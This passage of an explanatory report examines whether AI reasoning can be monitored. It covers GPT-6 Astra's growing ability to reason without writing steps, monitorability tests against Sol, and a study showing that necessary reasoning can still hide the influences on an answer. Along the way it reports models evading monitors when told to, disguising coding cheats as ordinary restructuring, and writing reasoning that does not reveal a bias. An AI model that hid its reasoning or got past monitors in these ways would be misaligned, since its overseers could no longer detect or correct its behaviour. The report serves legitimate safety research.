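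Deciding what the standard should limit is harder. A ban on loops would be simple to state, but a developer could get the same hidden depth by stacking more layers, each with its own weights, and that design may even perform better. A limit on how many layers a model can execute between readable tokens would cover both designs. It would also have to cover methods like Coconut, in which the model can go through many passes without writing a token. Two models of equal depth can still differ in how much of their reasoning is visible in their text, so a depth limit would need to be paired with tests of monitorability, such as those Davies and Bearman want developers to publish.

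OpenAI made one such commitment in Astra's system card, promising that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. As Gizmodo points out, the card doesn't define the limit. Pachocki has since called for mandatory safety requirements across the industry, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. As of early October 2026, no leading developer appears to have published a numerical limit on hidden computation.

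## How much the newest models can do without writing their reasoning

Testers can measure how much a model can work out internally by making it answer without writing any reasoning, which tests this ability more directly than counting the layers the model runs. GPT-6 Astra does far better under this condition than earlier OpenAI models, and its written reasoning is also less informative to a monitor.

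### Half an hour of mathematics without a written step

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave OpenAI's models competition mathematics problems to answer with no chain of thought. It measured each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human would need for problems that the model solves 50% of the time. OpenAI reports AISI's figures in Astra's system card as 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, an 8.6-fold increase from one flagship model to the next.

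AISI warned that contamination may have inflated Astra's figure. If the training data contained some of the problems, Astra could have reproduced memorized answers instead of working them out. AISI also had little time for its tests.

A separate estimate supports a large increase. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a broader set of tasks and puts the horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra gets close to full marks on these tasks. Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that need several dependent steps, such as following a chain of references or solving puzzles. Leaked competition problems are unlikely to explain those gains.

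The same researchers had earlier used data from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast this horizon. Their median prediction was that it could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Even the low end of their range for Astra is above the 7 minutes predicted for 2028.

OpenAI has no plans to offer customers a mode in which Astra answers without writing out its reasoning. Astra's ability to do this still matters in ordinary use, because a model can omit from its chain of thought anything it can work out internally.

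### Where Astra is harder to monitor than Sol

OpenAI ran its monitorability evaluations on Astra and Sol, using Sol as the monitor for both. It gave the monitor either the reasoning alone, the actions and final outputs alone, or everything. With only the reasoning, the monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. It also did worse on Astra when given everything, but better when given only actions and outputs.

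The table compares the two models on individual tests when their reasoning is of similar length and the monitor sees only that reasoning. The comparisons at short lengths exclude empty chains of thought.

| Test | Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|
| Harmful side tasks | Slightly lower at short lengths, nearly level at longer ones |
| Health questions with missing evidence | No worse at short lengths, nearly level at longer ones |
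| Coding tasks that tempt the model to cheat | Lower at short lengths, no real difference at longer ones |
| Health questions where the patient suggests a diagnosis | Lower even at longer lengths |
| Destructive actions | Lower even at longer lengths |
| Getting the user's consent before acting | Too little overlap in length for a firm comparison |

Most of the overall gap comes from Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often omit the evidence a monitor needs and are more often empty or nearly empty. At medium reasoning effort, Astra writes much less than Sol and scores lower on almost every test. A customer who switches models and keeps the same effort setting therefore loses more monitorability than the comparison at equal length suggests.

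Length doesn't explain everything. When a patient suggests a diagnosis, Astra's answers shift in response, but its reasoning appears to argue for them independently. On the coding tasks, Astra often describes a cheat as ordinary restructuring, while Sol more openly describes it as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard this wording as proof of deliberate concealment. AISI found Astra's reasoning generally understandable but more compressed than that of its predecessors, with more unclear phrases.

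Some of the information now appears in the final answer instead. On the diagnosis test and a test that plants an encoded answer, Astra's outputs mention the planted influence more often than Sol's. OpenAI considers this a clear improvement, but attributes several of the other gains on actions and outputs to quirks of the tests.

In tests where the models were told to evade monitoring, Astra evaded it more often than Sol, but apparently not on tasks that Astra could complete only by reasoning in writing.

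The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in September that it was too early to tell whether AISI's findings on Astra would become a trend, The Stack reported. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concluded from tests of unreleased models that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### Whether greater capability explains the decline

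OpenAI's staff mostly blame greater capability. Part of their evidence concerns *controllability*, a model's ability to follow instructions about the form of its reasoning. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that controllability rose with the ability to solve tasks without reasoning. It was "quite confident" that changes in architecture, including Astra's limited recurrent depth, had not caused the rise in controllability, and "fairly confident" that there had been no significant direct grading of the reasoning.

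*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives two causes that fit this account. Better pretraining makes models more capable without written reasoning, and models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. A third cause has more to do with how developers now train and use models. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, so training pressure can reach the reasoning even if nobody grades it directly.

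The size of the jump is one reason to doubt that greater capability explains all of it. Astra is generally a stronger model than Sol, so its time horizon was likely to increase somewhat, but the forecast from seven years of data put a 30-minute horizon several years away. The pattern during training also changed. Controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models, and OpenAI had seen no lasting decline in monitorability during the two frontier runs it studied in 2025. Something in the architecture, data or training may therefore have changed as well. Besides recurrent depth and indirect pressure, possible causes include accidental grading of the reasoning, which Anthropic has disclosed in its own training, and pretraining text that describes how companies monitor their models.

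OpenAI's later paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), reports that better text prediction and "some architectural changes" improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training data written by other models can increase controllability. These findings are compatible with the system card, which ruled out architecture only as a cause of higher controllability. But the first finding weakens Korbak's broader claim that architecture did not contribute to the fall in monitorability.

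The November study uses both abilities as imperfect proxies for how easily a model can be monitored. According to Inc. Russia, a business publication, the models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading monitors. OpenAI still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

A developer could separate the possible causes by training a set of smaller models that differ in one respect at a time, putting them all through reinforcement learning, and testing their monitorability directly.

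| Possible cause | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent depth | One or two passes through the same layers | Two passes give a longer horizon without reasoning and lower monitorability |
| Training text | With or without text about monitoring or text written by models | Including the text raises controllability and lowers monitorability |
| Pressure on the reasoning | How much of the surrounding text training grades | More grading makes the reasoning less informative at the same length |
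| Capability alone | Pretraining compute | Monitorability falls with capability in the same way in every version |

The test of recurrent depth should compare models that predict text equally well, not just models trained with equal compute. Looping can itself improve prediction, so matching only compute would mix the effect of hidden depth with the effect of greater capability. Even with this control, a result in small models might not hold at Astra's scale.

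The legibility tax depends on what caused the decline. If recurrent depth caused much of it, a developer could remove the recurrence and train with more compute, at most 1.22 times as much in the largest matched experiments. If capability alone is responsible, the decline will come with every better model, and the developer will have to spend compute on additional reasoning or find another way to monitor.

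### The cost of reasoning the model doesn't need

If a model can solve a task unaided, requiring it to explain itself first should not lower its accuracy, but the explanation takes tokens and time. Suppose the answer takes a tokens, the model needs n tokens of reasoning to be accurate, and a monitor needs m tokens of reasoning. When m is larger than n, the extra cost of monitorability is

(m − n) / (n + a)

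The table uses made-up numbers, with a 100-token answer and a monitor that needs 1,000 tokens. It assumes every token takes the same compute and ignores the compute needed to read the prompt.

| Reasoning the model needs | Tokens without the requirement | Tokens with the requirement | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 0% |
| 500 | 600 | 1,100 | 83% |
| 0 | 100 | 1,100 | 1,000% |

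The least capable model already writes more than the monitor needs, so monitoring doesn't lengthen its output. The most capable one has to write 11 times as much as it otherwise would. At 100 tokens a second, its answer takes 11 seconds instead of one, which could make it too slow for conversation or for an agent that makes thousands of small decisions in sequence.

In absolute terms, though, the capable model with the requirement still writes only about half as much as the weakest one. The developer loses a saving but pays no more than before, unless the price per token has risen.

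This calculation also assumes that the extra text is informative and not just a justification written after the fact. Astra's results suggest that longer reasoning recovers most of the lost monitorability on several tests, but not on the diagnosis test, where the longer text still gives an argument that looks independent.

Giving a monitor more text can make it miss more violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes an AISI simulation in which a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, monitored GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the record of actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not explained why the monitor got worse or said how many records the comparison covered. In OpenAI's main evaluations, by contrast, access to the reasoning helped substantially. AISI warns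 that models from the same family may share blind spots, which a monitor from another developer might avoid.

### When the written steps are necessary

Monitoring should work better on harder tasks, because the model has to write down at least some of its steps. In a 2025 study, Scott Emmons and his colleagues argued that known failures of monitoring came from tasks that models could solve without a chain of thought, and that reasoning becomes monitorable when it is necessary. If so, tasks that a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning would remain monitorable with no further loss of capability.

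In October, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They gave models hard classification problems, such as choosing among ten thyroid conditions from a patient's details and laboratory results. They counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without it.

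To test whether a detail influenced the answer, they deleted it from the prompt and sampled the model again, up to 2,000 times for each version. As in the tests with planted hints, the change in the model's answers gives the minimum share of right answers that the detail influenced. The score is the share of right answers whose reasoning uses the detail, divided by this minimum and capped at 1. If the minimum for the patient's sex is 20% and the reasoning uses it in 5% of the right answers, the score is 0.25.

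For Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct thyroid diagnoses for which its reasoning was necessary, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never used either detail, so both scores were close to zero. On a second medical dataset, with 48 possible conditions, the model also often did not acknowledge the influence of age and sex.

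The patient's sex and the thyroxine field influenced the answer mostly through the model's written reasoning, even though the text did not acknowledge their influence. Bürger and colleagues tested the alternative, that the model used its written steps for other work, such as interpreting the laboratory values, and considered these details only when it gave the answer. They took reasoning that the model had written without the detail in the prompt and stopped it where the answer settled. They then added the detail to the prompt, kept the internal state of the reasoning fixed and asked for the answer. If the detail acted separately from the reasoning, this should have reproduced most of its effect, but it reproduced only about 7% of the effect of sex and about 14% of the effect of the thyroxine field.

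Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when the model has to spend many consecutive steps on the very thing the monitor is looking for. A model that must plan a complicated theft in writing, for example, would probably reveal it. Monitoring may fail when a detail slightly biases many steps that are mainly about something else, because no single step needs to mention the detail. A model that is slightly biased against a group of loan applicants might therefore not reveal the bias. Bürger and colleagues did not test the case of many consecutive steps, but they think the near-perfect monitoring in the 2025 study probably came from tasks of that kind.

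The experiment has other limits. It used harmless tasks and models of up to 31 billion parameters, partly because the experiment took about 5,000 hours of computing on data-centre chips. The score doesn't penalise false alarms, so a model that claimed to use every detail would score perfectly. The score also depends on the assumption that any detail that substantially affects the answers is important enough for the reasoning to mention. And a monitor might infer some influences from the steps even when the text doesn't state them. Exame cites work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava on explanations that had failed a test for mentioning a hint. For some models, other measures rated more than half of those explanations as faithful.
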